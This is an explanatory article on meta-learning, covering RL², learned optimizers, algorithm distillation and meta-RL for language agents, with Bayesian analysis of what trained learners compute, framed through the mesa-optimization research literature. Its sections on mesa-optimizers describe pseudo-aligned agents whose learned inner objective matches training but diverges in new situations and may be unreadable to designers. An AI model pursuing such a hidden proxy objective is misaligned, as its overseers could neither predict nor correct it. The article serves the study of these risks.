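# Meta-learning as deliberate mesa-optimization

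## What does it mean to train a system to learn?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which training produces a system that itself learns. Ordinary training produces a system that does one job, such as telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, while meta-learning produces a system that can learn new jobs from a family of related ones, ideally much faster than a system starting from scratch. Researchers have pursued the idea since the 1980s, largely because they wanted machines that need less data. AI safety researchers later took an interest because meta-learning provides the clearest known cases of one optimizing process, the training, producing a second one inside the trained system.

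A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and training means adjusting those numbers. The usual method is gradient descent. A program scores the network's errors with a number called the loss, computes which small change in each weight would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the network is an agent that takes actions and receives rewards, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that brought more reward more likely. In both cases, engineers commonly freeze the weights when training ends, but some meta-learned systems continue to learn with their weights frozen.

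### A new pair of slot machines every day

Suppose an agent gets 100 pulls a day on two slot machines. Each machine pays one coin with a fixed probability, which changes overnight and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent isn't told the probabilities. If it always plays the left machine, it will average 50 coins a day. If it knew in advance which machine was better, it would average about 67, since the larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. Learning can therefore gain the agent at most about 17 coins a day on average, and to get any of them it has to use some pulls to find out which machine is better and then play that one.

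Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues ran this experiment at DeepMind and reported it in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). They trained a network with a memory on 20,000 such days. On each pull it received its last action, the reward that followed, and the number of the pull. Then they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs of machines. Compared with always playing the better machine, it lost less than two standard hand-designed strategies (Thompson sampling and UCB) but more than Gittins indices, which the researchers treated as the optimal benchmark. The score is somewhat flattering because it averages the best five of 100 training configurations, though the researchers picked those five on one half of the test days and scored them on the other half. A more telling result is that performance dropped to chance when they removed the reward from the inputs, since the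 network then had fixed weights and no information about which machine was better.

The *outer loop* is the training process, which adjusts the weights a little at a time over thousands of days. The *inner loop* is the agent's adaptation to the machines within a single day, while the weights stay fixed. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) uses the same terms, along with *task distribution* for the possible tasks and their frequencies, and *lifetime* for all the experience the agent gets on one task. In the casino, one lifetime is 100 pulls.

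The score that the outer loop tries to raise is the *outer objective*. For the slot machines it is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(p_1,p_2)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the day's two payout probabilities, and $r_t$ is 1 if pull $t$ paid a coin and 0 otherwise. The expectation is an average over possible days and over the luck of the pulls. Nothing in this formula mentions learning. It counts coins, and training produces a learner only because learners collect more of them.

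Small changes to the formula change the kind of learner that training produces. Beck and colleagues give a general version in which the designer can leave the first $K$ episodes of a lifetime out of the sum. The learner can then practice without penalty, which leads to bolder exploration than when every reward counts from the start. They also note that training a learning procedure takes far more data than training a single skill, and that a procedure fitted to one collection of tasks may do worse on others.

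### Three families

The casino agent is a *memory-based learner*. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) built agents of the same kind in the same month, in *RL²*, and the approach is now known by that name. An ordinary "slow" reinforcement learning algorithm sets the network's weights, which encode the "fast" learning algorithm. The network's activations, the temporary numbers that change as it runs, store the fast algorithm's state on the current task. A lifetime in their set-up can span several episodes. In one of their tasks, the agent enters the same maze several times and keeps its memory between visits, so the best plan is to search the maze thoroughly on the first visit and walk straight to the target on later ones.

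*Learned optimizers* are networks whose output is a change to some other network's weights. Plain gradient descent moves weights $\theta$ by the rule $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\nabla f(\theta_t)$, where $f$ is the loss, $\nabla f$ its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and $\alpha$ a step size that a person picks. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-written step with the output of a small network $g$ that has weights $\phi$ of its own:

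$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+g_t(\nabla f(\theta_t),\phi).$$

They called $g$ the optimizer and the network under training the optimizee. The outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to lower the optimizee's loss, summed over the steps of a training run and averaged over many different functions $f$. In the casino example, a fresh network would arrive each morning, and the learned optimizer would compute each change to its weights during the day. For years, such optimizers tended to break down on tasks much larger than those they had trained on. *Celo2* (2026) reports a learned optimizer that took 4.5 GPU hours to train and beat well-tuned AdamW, the standard method, on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than any it had trained on.

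In the remaining family, the learned part is the *objective or update rule* that a new agent trains under. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that works this way. Reinforcement learning agents normally improve by lowering a loss that a researcher wrote as an equation, but here a separate "meta-network" defines the loss. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns under the shared meta-network, and the outer loop then changes the meta-network in the direction that would have improved the agents' performance. The researchers obtained one rule from the standard benchmark of 57 Atari games and used it, unchanged, to train new agents in two other collections of environments. In the casino, this would amount to learning the formula that each day's novice uses to turn wins and losses into corrections.

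The families differ in their *inner objective*, the criterion that the inner loop uses on a given task, and the difference matters a good deal for safety. With a learned optimizer, the designer chooses the loss that supplies the gradients. In the DeepMind system, training produces the loss, but the loss sits in a separate network that researchers can test by giving it inputs and examining its outputs. A memory-based learner may have no such separate component. If the casino agent has an inner objective at all, it is implicit in the same weights that do everything else.

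### Optimizers and mesa-optimizers

The standard vocabulary for this situation comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an *optimizer* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on what happens inside a system, regardless of its effects. A bottle cap, the paper's example of a non-optimizer, keeps water in the bottle very well, but it is the result of a person's search and runs no search itself.

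Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*, which are other names for the outer loop and outer objective. Most trained networks are more like the bottle cap. An image classifier, for example, generally applies a fixed calculation without searching. But training could also find a network that runs its own search, such as one that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the criterion it uses in its search is the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion training happened to find that produced good scores, rather than one a programmer wrote.

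Under the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own criterion, Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right].$$

Training picks the weights $\theta^*$ whose behaviour $\pi_\theta$ scores best on the base objective. The network's behaviour is whatever scores best on its mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training therefore acts on the mesa-objective only through behaviour, and two different mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score on the base objective.

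Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward, so training cannot distinguish an agent that pursues one from an agent that pursues the other. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, which would make it *robustly aligned*. Or it may competently navigate to a red object, which would make it *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. If it gets lost, the failure is one of competence. They call closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the *inner alignment problem*. The *outer alignment problem* is the older worry that the base objective fails to capture what the programmers want.

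On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger explained why he defines optimizers by their internals, even though behaviour is easier to observe. A network with an internal objective and a network with a collection of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then differ in a new situation, which is the case that matters for safety. He also thinks that one cannot estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside. Hubinger and colleagues concede that it would be hard to establish whether a given model meets this definition, given how little anyone could see inside neural networks when they wrote.

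### One level up, one level down

*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "mesa", Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta", "above". The paper uses *meta-optimization* for cases where the task itself is optimization, meaning that someone sets out to create a good optimizer and training produces one. *Mesa-optimization* can occur with any task, when the model ends up optimizing internally because doing so helps it perform the task.

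Learned optimizers belong on the "meta" side. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' work, a standard hand-designed method called ADAM trains the learned optimizer, the learned optimizer trains a small network, and the small network classifies handwritten digits. The researchers planned every level, and the learned optimizer's only function is to produce weight updates. Hubinger and colleagues grant that such a model is a learned optimizer in a sense, but treat it as a different phenomenon from the one that worries them. By the same reasoning, the DeepMind update rule belongs on this side too.

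The casino agent's job, by contrast, is to pull levers. Its builders specified only a training algorithm and a network that picks a machine, so any learning process that runs during the day has appeared inside the network, one level below the training. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly say that meta-learning can also work through mesa-optimization, and they name RL² and the work of Wang and colleagues as the existing research that seems closest to producing mesa-optimizers. The researchers still hoped for an inner learner and deliberately chose tasks that reward one. People disagree about how much such a case reveals about inner optimizers that nobody wanted.

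"Closest to" is the right strength of claim, because learning and searching are different things. One of the baselines that Duan and colleagues used is a rule that keeps a tally for each machine, usually plays the one with the best record, and occasionally tries one at random. With five machines and 100 pulls, this rule earned 75.4 coins on average, against 78.7 for their trained network and 49.9 for random play. The rule clearly learns over the 100 pulls, but whether it searches depends on how broadly one defines search. Comparing five tallies could count as a search over five options, but then almost anything would count. The essay *Selection vs Control* points out that the 2019 definition covers selection processes, which look through candidates, but not control processes, such as a thermostat. A frozen network whose play improves over the 100 pulls might contain either. "Inner learner"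 is the safer name for it, because calling it a "mesa-optimizer" is a further claim that needs evidence about its internals.

Hubinger and colleagues organise their paper around two questions, and both apply to deliberately built learners. The first is when training produces an inner optimizer. If the left machine paid better every day, an agent that always pulled left would collect as many coins as any learner could, so the outer objective would not favour a learner. The second is how an inner optimizer's objective relates to the outer one. In the plain casino, the coins are among the agent's inputs, so its objective could be to collect them, though this isn't guaranteed. *What is inner alignment?* describes a variant in which the machines show a set of readings instead of a payout. A fixed function turns the readings into coins, and only the training process receives the coins. To play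 well, the agent needs its own stand-in for that function somewhere in its weights, where its designers may be unable to read it.

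## How does reinforcement learning produce a network that learns with fixed weights?

The casino agent can learn during the day because its network is *recurrent*, which means that it carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step, a formula combines the old hidden state with the new inputs to produce an updated hidden state and an action. The weights are the constants in that formula. They can stay fixed while the hidden state changes with everything that happens. After ten pulls, for example, the hidden state might contain a tally for each machine. A network with random weights keeps nothing useful in its hidden state. RL² finds weights that make the network store useful information there, and it needs only an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to do so.

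### The procedure

RL² training repeats the following steps many thousands of times:

1. The training program draws a task at random from the task distribution and clears the network's hidden state.
2. At each step, the network receives the current observation, its own last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It updates its hidden state and picks an action.
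3. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting position. The task stays the same and the network keeps its hidden state.
4. After a fixed number of episodes the lifetime is over, and the program goes back to the first step.
5. Once it has a batch of lifetimes, the outer loop adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a whole lifetime.

For the last step, Duan and colleagues used an algorithm called TRPO, and Wang and colleagues used advantage actor-critic. Both are general-purpose methods that aren't designed for learning to learn, so the learner has to come from the way the experience is arranged. The network receives the last action and reward as inputs because they are often the only clue to which task the agent is facing. The hidden state has to carry over between episodes, or the agent would start its second attempt knowing nothing from the first. The score has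 to cover the whole lifetime, because if each episode counted separately, time spent exploring in the first one would only lower the agent's score.

As a formula, the outer objective is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{nT-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],\qquad h_t=(s_0,a_0,r_0,d_0,\ldots,s_t).$$

Here $M$ is a task from the distribution $\rho$, and a lifetime consists of $n$ episodes of $T$ steps. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. The policy $\pi_\theta$ chooses each action $a_t$ from the history $h_t$, which contains all the states $s$, actions $a$, rewards $r$ and end-of-episode flags $d$ so far. The hidden state is the network's compressed version of this history.

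In a single, fixed task of the standard kind, the agent would not need the history, because the current state already contains everything relevant to the choice. Here it does need it, because nobody tells the agent what $M$ is. The reward it can expect from an action $a$ is an average over the tasks it might be in:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid h_t,a]=\sum_M P(M\mid h_t)\,r_M(s_t,a).$$

Two histories can end in the same state but give different probabilities $P(M\mid h_t)$, and so favour different actions. A policy that looked only at the state would have to act the same way in both cases. Duan and colleagues add the condition that different tasks must require different strategies, which would not hold if the left machine paid better every day. *Bayes-optimal* play achieves the best average result possible for a history-based policy, and *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement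 Learning* (2022) describes a fully converged RL² network as mimicking it.

### Two arms, two pulls

A small example shows where the pressure to learn comes from. Suppose one arm pays a coin with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and a fair coin toss each morning decides which is which. A lifetime is two pulls. The first pull earns 0.5 on average, whatever the agent does. Say it pulls the left arm and wins. The probability that left is the good arm is now

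$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8,$$

so a second pull on the left earns $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ on average. After a loss, the same arithmetic favours the right arm, again with 0.68. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss therefore averages 1.18 coins per lifetime. Always pulling left averages 1.00, and so does alternating or choosing at random. In fact every policy that ignores the outcome of the first pull averages exactly 1.00, because each arm is the good one on half of the days.

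Let $q$ be the probability that the network follows the stay-or-switch rule. Its second pull earns $0.68q+0.32(1-q)=0.32+0.36q$ on average. A network with random weights has a $q$ of about 0.5. Any small change in the weights that raises $q$ raises the outer return in proportion, and no other change in behaviour raises it. So the outer loop trains the network to make its second action depend on its first reward, even though it optimizes only the number of coins earned.

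In longer lifetimes, the best policy needs more than the last outcome. The third pull can still earn only 0.68 on average, because the second result either confirms the first or cancels it. The fourth can earn about 0.74, and the average for later pulls approaches 0.8 as evidence accumulates. The network can earn these higher rewards only if its hidden state carries something like a running count.

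The arms in this example are mirror images, so every pull is equally informative and the agent never has to give up reward to gain information. Wang and colleagues built a task where it does. Of the eleven arms, ten are ordinary. One of these, the target, pays 5, and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount encodes which arm is the target. A lifetime is five pulls. The eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random ordinary arm, but an agent that pulls it first and then plays the target four times averages 20.55 in total. An agent that searches the ordinary arms one by one averages 11. The trained network learned to pull the informative arm exactly once and then exploit the target. Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that randomly samples a guess about the task and plays the arm that is best under that guess, never pulls the informative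 arm, because that arm isn't the best one in any possible task.

### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues also trained networks on mirror-image arms like those in the example, with several sets of probabilities. These networks performed about as well as Gittins indices and better than a network trained on independent arms, which had no chance to learn that a loss on one arm is evidence in favor of the other. However, they played worse on independent arms.

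Duan and colleagues also tested their network on larger problems. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it averaged 438.9 coins against 463.7 for the Gittins index strategy, a much larger gap than on small problems. To find out why, they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, and it performed as well as the strategy itself. The network could therefore represent a better learning algorithm than the one reinforcement learning had found in the outer loop.

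Bandit problems involve no planning, so the next test used small random decision processes. Each had ten states and five actions, with random average rewards and random probabilities of moving between states. An episode lasted ten steps. When a lifetime was 10 episodes, the network earned a total reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of six hand-designed methods and 100.1 for random play. At 100 episodes, it earned 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed method earned 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues explain the early advantage by noting that each task has 140 free quantities, too many to estimate from 100 steps of experience, so it works better to stop exploring and start exploiting sooner. The outer loop had trained the network for exactly that lifetime. They suspect the network did worse at 100 episodes because longer lifetimes are harder for the outer loop to optimize.

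Their last experiment was the maze task, with images as input. The researchers trained the network on 1,000 small mazes, with two visits to each, and tested it on 1,000 new ones. It took 52.4 steps on average to reach the target on the first visit and 39.1 on the second. In nearly 92% of the mazes, the second visit took no longer than the first. Over three further visits, more than it had been given in training, the average was about 43 steps, so the network kept most of its gain but did not improve further. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and Duan and colleagues report that results varied greatly with the random initial weights.

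Wang and colleagues saw the same unreliability in a task modelled on Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. The agent chooses ten times between two unfamiliar pictures, one of which always brings a reward. The first choice is a guess. Successful networks picked the right picture on every later attempt, with pictures they had never seen in training. But even with the best settings and the better of two architectures, only 43% of training runs reached that level, so meeting the conditions for a learner doesn't guarantee that a particular run will produce one.

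The learned procedure can differ from the algorithm that trained it. In another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, the payout probabilities drifted slowly in some lifetimes and jumped about in others, and the agent was not told which kind of lifetime it was in. The researchers fitted a textbook learning rule to the network's choices and found that its effective learning rate was higher in the volatile lifetimes. The outer loop's learning rate did not depend on volatility.

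### Copying an algorithm, and scaling up

Reward in the outer loop turned out to be dispensable. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on thousands of tasks and saved everything that happened, from the clumsy beginning of each run to the competent end. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict each next action from the history before it:

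$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{\text{tasks}}\sum_t\log P_\theta(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the current observation. This is pure imitation. But the agent in the data keeps getting better, so an accurate prediction of its next action has to include the improvement. After training, the researchers froze the transformer, put it in a new task and let it predict its own next action over and over. It learned the task by trial and error.

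Two comparisons support that explanation. A transformer trained only on expert behaviour, which contains no improvement, mostly failed to explore or learn. The context, the history that the transformer can read at once, also had to cover two to four episodes before a near-optimal learner appeared, because a shorter one leaves out the improvement between episodes. In grid rooms with invisible goals, the distilled learner matched an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps, and in a 3D water maze it came within 13%. It also learned from fewer episodes than the algorithm it had copied, though that algorithm ended up slightly better. Part of the speed-up comes from the data, because the source algorithm spread its experience over many parallel copies and each copy's own history shows fast improvement. Laskin and colleagues got a similar effect by keeping only every tenth episode of a single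 history.

DeepMind took the opposite route with its Adaptive Agent, which keeps the RL² recipe and enlarges everything. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained it in a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Tasks have rules about what happens when objects touch, for instance that a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish and a purple cube appears, and the environment can hide some or all of these rules. The agent gets between one and six attempts at a task during training. Its memory survives from one attempt to the next, and it goes blank when the task changes. (The team calls an attempt a "trial" and the whole lifetime an "episode", the reverse of Duan and colleagues' usage.)

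On over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks, the frozen agent scored higher when it had more attempts. It kept improving up to 13 attempts, more than twice the training maximum. In a task where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, it tried different pairs at first, then repeated the right one with less wasted movement once it had found it. Human players also attempted 30 hand-made tasks. The agent's median score rose with experience about as steeply as theirs, although the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

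A plain recurrent network of the same size, the architecture used in 2016, did not adapt in this world. Networks that could look back at stored past activations did adapt, and larger ones with longer memories did better, especially when they had many attempts. Sampling training tasks uniformly worked much worse than choosing tasks at the limit of the agent's current ability, because most random tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn from. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than training on 200 million.

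### Language-model agents

A language model can already use its context, the text it reads before producing each new word, as memory. If the transcript of a first attempt stays in the context, the second attempt can depend on it while the weights stay fixed. There is only weak evidence that good models learn from experience this way without further training. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines frozen models that receive a plain list of their past attempts and rewards, and concludes that they behave more like models copying examples than like reinforcement learners. In *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash played ten rounds of a game in which the player must find a number between 1 and 1,000. The answer was always one of the same three numbers, but the models kept starting near 500 and halving the range, as if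 each round were the first.

Ordinary reinforcement learning does little to fix this, because it scores each attempt separately. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the RL² idea in a system called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task, all from the same starting position, and stops when it succeeds. An action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ earns credit

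$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)}.$$

The first term is the reward over the rest of the current attempt. The sum adds the rewards $g_0^{(m)}$ of all later attempts, each multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ once for every attempt it lies ahead of the current one. Jiang and colleagues mostly used $\gamma_{\text{traj}}=0.6$. If the model fails twice and then earns a reward of 1 on the third attempt, its moves in the first attempt receive a credit of about $0.6^2=0.36$. Under ordinary reinforcement learning they would receive nothing, even if they had revealed a lot about the task.

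LaMer also makes the model write a short reflection after each failed attempt on what went wrong and what to do next. The reflection goes into the context, and the outer loop trains the model's reflections on the reward of the next attempt, so the model learns to write ones that help. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the success rate within three attempts was 55.9% when the context held both transcripts and reflections and 34.8% with transcripts alone. In a simulated web shop, the reflections made almost no difference.

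The table compares the success rates, in percent, of LaMer and the best ordinary reinforcement learning method. Both use the same small model (Qwen3-4B) and the same number of attempts per training update.

| Task | First attempt, ordinary RL | First attempt, LaMer | Within three, ordinary RL | Within three, LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
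| Web shop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

The ordinarily trained model gains at most about three points from two extra attempts, while LaMer gains between 13 and 30. On MineSweeper and the web shop, LaMer does worse on the first attempt, as one would expect if it spends part of that attempt gathering information. It also does better on two kinds of household task it had not trained on, scoring 81.0% against 58.1% on one and 50.2% against 36.0% on the other. LaMer took about twice as long to train, because attempts that depend on each other can't run in parallel.

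These margins may not carry over to other set-ups. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reran LaMer on the same base model but let the model reason at length before acting, and ordinary reinforcement learning beat it on Sokoban (71.9% against 68.8%) and on the web shop (79.7% against 70.3%). They were promoting a rival method, but that method belongs to the same family as LaMer and beat ordinary training on both tasks. It rewards each attempt by its improvement on the one before, $R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1})$. Without discounting, these differences add up to the score of the last attempt, so early failures don't reduce the total reward. The trained model accordingly starts badly on Sokoban, at 40.6%, and finishes at 77.3%.

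These results don't show whether the model has learned how to learn or has just become good at three particular games. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, designed their system, ORBIT, to address that question. They trained the model on five games (rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack) and tested it only on two others, maze navigation and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model plays three episodes of a game in one context, and its reward is the number of episodes it wins. There is no separate reflection step, although the prompt tells the model to use information from earlier episodes.

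By the third episode, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 55% of the mazes, compared with 45% for the same model after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same five games and 22% for the untrained model. On Mastermind the figures were 59%, 21% and 27%, in the same order, so ordinary training made the model slightly worse at that game. After a failed maze, ORBIT's model also visited more new squares on its next try than the ordinarily trained one, but the difference, 4.69 against 4.11, is weak evidence that it explores better. A 14-billion-parameter version matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the average of the two games. That comparison somewhat favors ORBIT, because for the larger models Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best third-episode score on the test games themselves. The games are also very small, with three guesses per episode in Mastermind and nine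 moves in the maze, partly because three full transcripts had to fit into the model's context.

Mittal and colleagues tried to separate two skills that such training might improve, gathering information and using it. They trained one model on sequences of ten related number-guessing rounds and another on single rounds, then had one model play the early rounds and the other continue from the transcript. Replacing the single-round model with the sequence-trained one in the later rounds raised the reward in those rounds by 13 to 30%, while making the same swap in the early rounds raised later-round reward by 1 to 17%. In this game, most of the benefit therefore came from better use of evidence already in the context. Across six games, sequence training earned 39% more total reward than single-round training. When the researchers trained on three games and tested on a fourth, the advantage over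 the untrained model averaged 14%, and on one of the four games it was under 2%.

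## What does a well-trained learner compute?

The outer loop only raises a score, and many ways of adapting within a lifetime might raise it. For memory-based learners, though, Ortega, Wang and colleagues showed in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that perfect training would produce a network that gives the same answers as Bayes' rule. The network behaves as if it started by assuming each task is as likely as it was in training, then revised those probabilities after every observation.

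### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

Prediction is the simplest case, because the learner has no actions to choose. Suppose the training program picks a coin with some probability of heads and tosses it a fixed number of times, and the network predicts the probability of heads before each toss. The program then clears the network's memory and picks another coin. The score is the *log-loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

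Let $M$ be the coin, $P(M)$ the frequency with which the program picks it, and $x$ a whole sequence of tosses. The network assigns the sequence a probability $\pi(x)$, the product of its predictions for the single tosses. Its average loss is

$$L(\pi)=\sum_M P(M)\sum_x P(x\mid M)\,\bigl[-\log\pi(x)\bigr].$$

The network never receives $M$, so $\pi(x)$ is the same whichever coin produced the tosses. One can therefore add up over the coins first:

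$$L(\pi)=-\sum_x P(x)\log\pi(x),\qquad P(x)=\sum_M P(M)\,P(x\mid M).$$

Adding and subtracting $\log P(x)$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(\pi)=\underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}_{\text{entropy}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the tosses are, and it doesn't depend on the weights. The KL divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from $P(x)$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree on every sequence that can occur. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving $\pi$ towards $P$. The minimum is $\pi^*=P$, the average of the probabilities of $x$ under each coin, weighted by how often that coin appears. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces this result to a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975.

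An average over coins may sound like a fixed guess, but it adapts. To get the prediction for toss $t$, divide the probability of the first $t$ tosses by the probability of the first $t-1$. By Bayes' rule, the result is

$$\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_M P(M\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid M,x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tosses so far. Each coin still contributes its own prediction, but its weight is now its probability in light of the evidence. (With only one coin in training, the weight could never move, and the best prediction would be a constant.)

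Suppose every probability of heads $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally common, and the first four tosses are three heads and a tail. A coin with probability $p$ produces them with probability $p^3(1-p)$, so the best prediction for the fifth toss is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^3(1-p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^3(1-p)\,dp}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{4}{6}.$$

The general rule is $(\text{heads}+1)/(\text{tosses}+2)$. Its prediction is closer to 1/2 than the raw frequency, 3/4, and the difference matters most early on. After a single head the raw frequency is 1, and a network that predicted heads with certainty would have infinite loss if the next toss were tails, which happens a third of the time.

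The network can learn this rule without performing the integral. Out of 60,000 training sequences, about 3,000 begin with those four tosses, and about 2,000 of these continue with heads. Coins that favour heads are over-represented among the 3,000 in the proportions that Bayes' rule gives, so a network that learns how often each beginning leads to each continuation learns the Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning a hard inference problem into curve fitting. They call the result *amortized*, meaning that the outer loop does the heavy computation in advance and the frozen network only has to run.

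The prediction of 4/6 depends on the distribution of coins in training. If the training coins favoured tails, with the density of coins with heads probability $p$ proportional to $(1-p)^4$, the rule would become $(\text{heads}+1)/(\text{tosses}+6)$, and the best prediction after the same four tosses would be 4/10. Each prediction is the best possible for its own task distribution.

The derivation also limits how much worse the learner predicts than a predictor that knows the true coin from the start. The mixture $P(x)$ contains the true coin's term, $P(M^*)P(x\mid M^*)$, and its other terms are at least zero, so the learner's total log-loss is higher by at most $-\log P(M^*)$. With eight equally common coins, the excess is at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits in total, however many tosses the learner sees. This bound assumes that the true coin belongs to the training collection.

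### A machine that keeps count

To apply the coin rule, a learner needs two numbers, the counts of heads and tails so far. Statisticians call these counts a *sufficient statistic* because they keep everything in the history that helps predict future tosses. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads should leave the learner in the same state. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 different pairs of counts.

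A recurrent network has the right form to keep such a summary. At each step it computes

$$(\pi_t,m_t)=f(x_{t-1},m_{t-1}),$$

where $m$ is its memory and $f$ is the function that the frozen weights define. Computer scientists call this a *state machine*. The memory is the state, each observation moves the machine to a new state, and each state determines an output. For the coins, the ideal machine is a grid in which a head moves one step in one direction and a tail one step in the other.

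Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed nearly the same grid, although the loss had no term for counting. But the log-loss depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't force the network to merge histories that require the same prediction, and two training runs can produce different machines with the same behaviour. Behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on how well $f$ generalizes, because training doesn't directly shape it.

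### Rewards in place of log-loss

In reinforcement learning, the ideal learner still weights the possible tasks by the evidence, but it also has to consider how its actions will change that evidence. Let $h$ be the history so far. The best achievable future reward after taking action $a$ is

$$Q(h,a)=\sum_r P(r\mid h,a)\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(h',a')\Bigr],$$

where $h'$ is the history extended by $a$ and the reward $r$, and $Q$ is zero once the lifetime ends. The probability $P(r\mid h,a)$ is again an average over tasks weighted by the evidence. Because $h'$ includes the new result, the value of an action includes the value of what the learner finds out by taking it, and the formula needs no separate bonus for exploring.

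Suppose a learner can play two slot machines. One is known to pay a coin with probability 0.55, and the other is equally likely to have any probability from 0 to 1. On the last pull the known machine is better, since the other pays 0.5 on average. With two pulls left, playing the known machine twice earns 1.10 on average. Trying the unknown machine first earns 0.5 on that pull. If it pays, its estimated probability rises to 2/3 and the learner plays it again; otherwise the learner switches to the known machine. The expected total is $0.5+0.5\times0.667+0.5\times0.55\approx1.108$, so exploring is slightly better. If the known machine paid with probability 0.6, exploring would be better only with at least four pulls left. The optimal amount of exploration thus depends on the length of the lifetime as well as on the task distribution, and training builds both into the weights.

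What the learner computes also depends on the outer objective. Ortega and colleagues describe a variant in which an expert for each task supplies the correct actions, and the network learns to predict them under the log-loss while choosing its own actions. The optimal policy is then Thompson sampling. It would never pull the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' eleven-arm task, whereas their network, which was trained on reward, does.

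Training for reward is harder than training for prediction. A network's predictions don't affect how the coins fall, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions, so a poor policy produces poor training data. The outer loop has to improve the policy and learn the statistics at the same time.

### Do trained networks match the theory?

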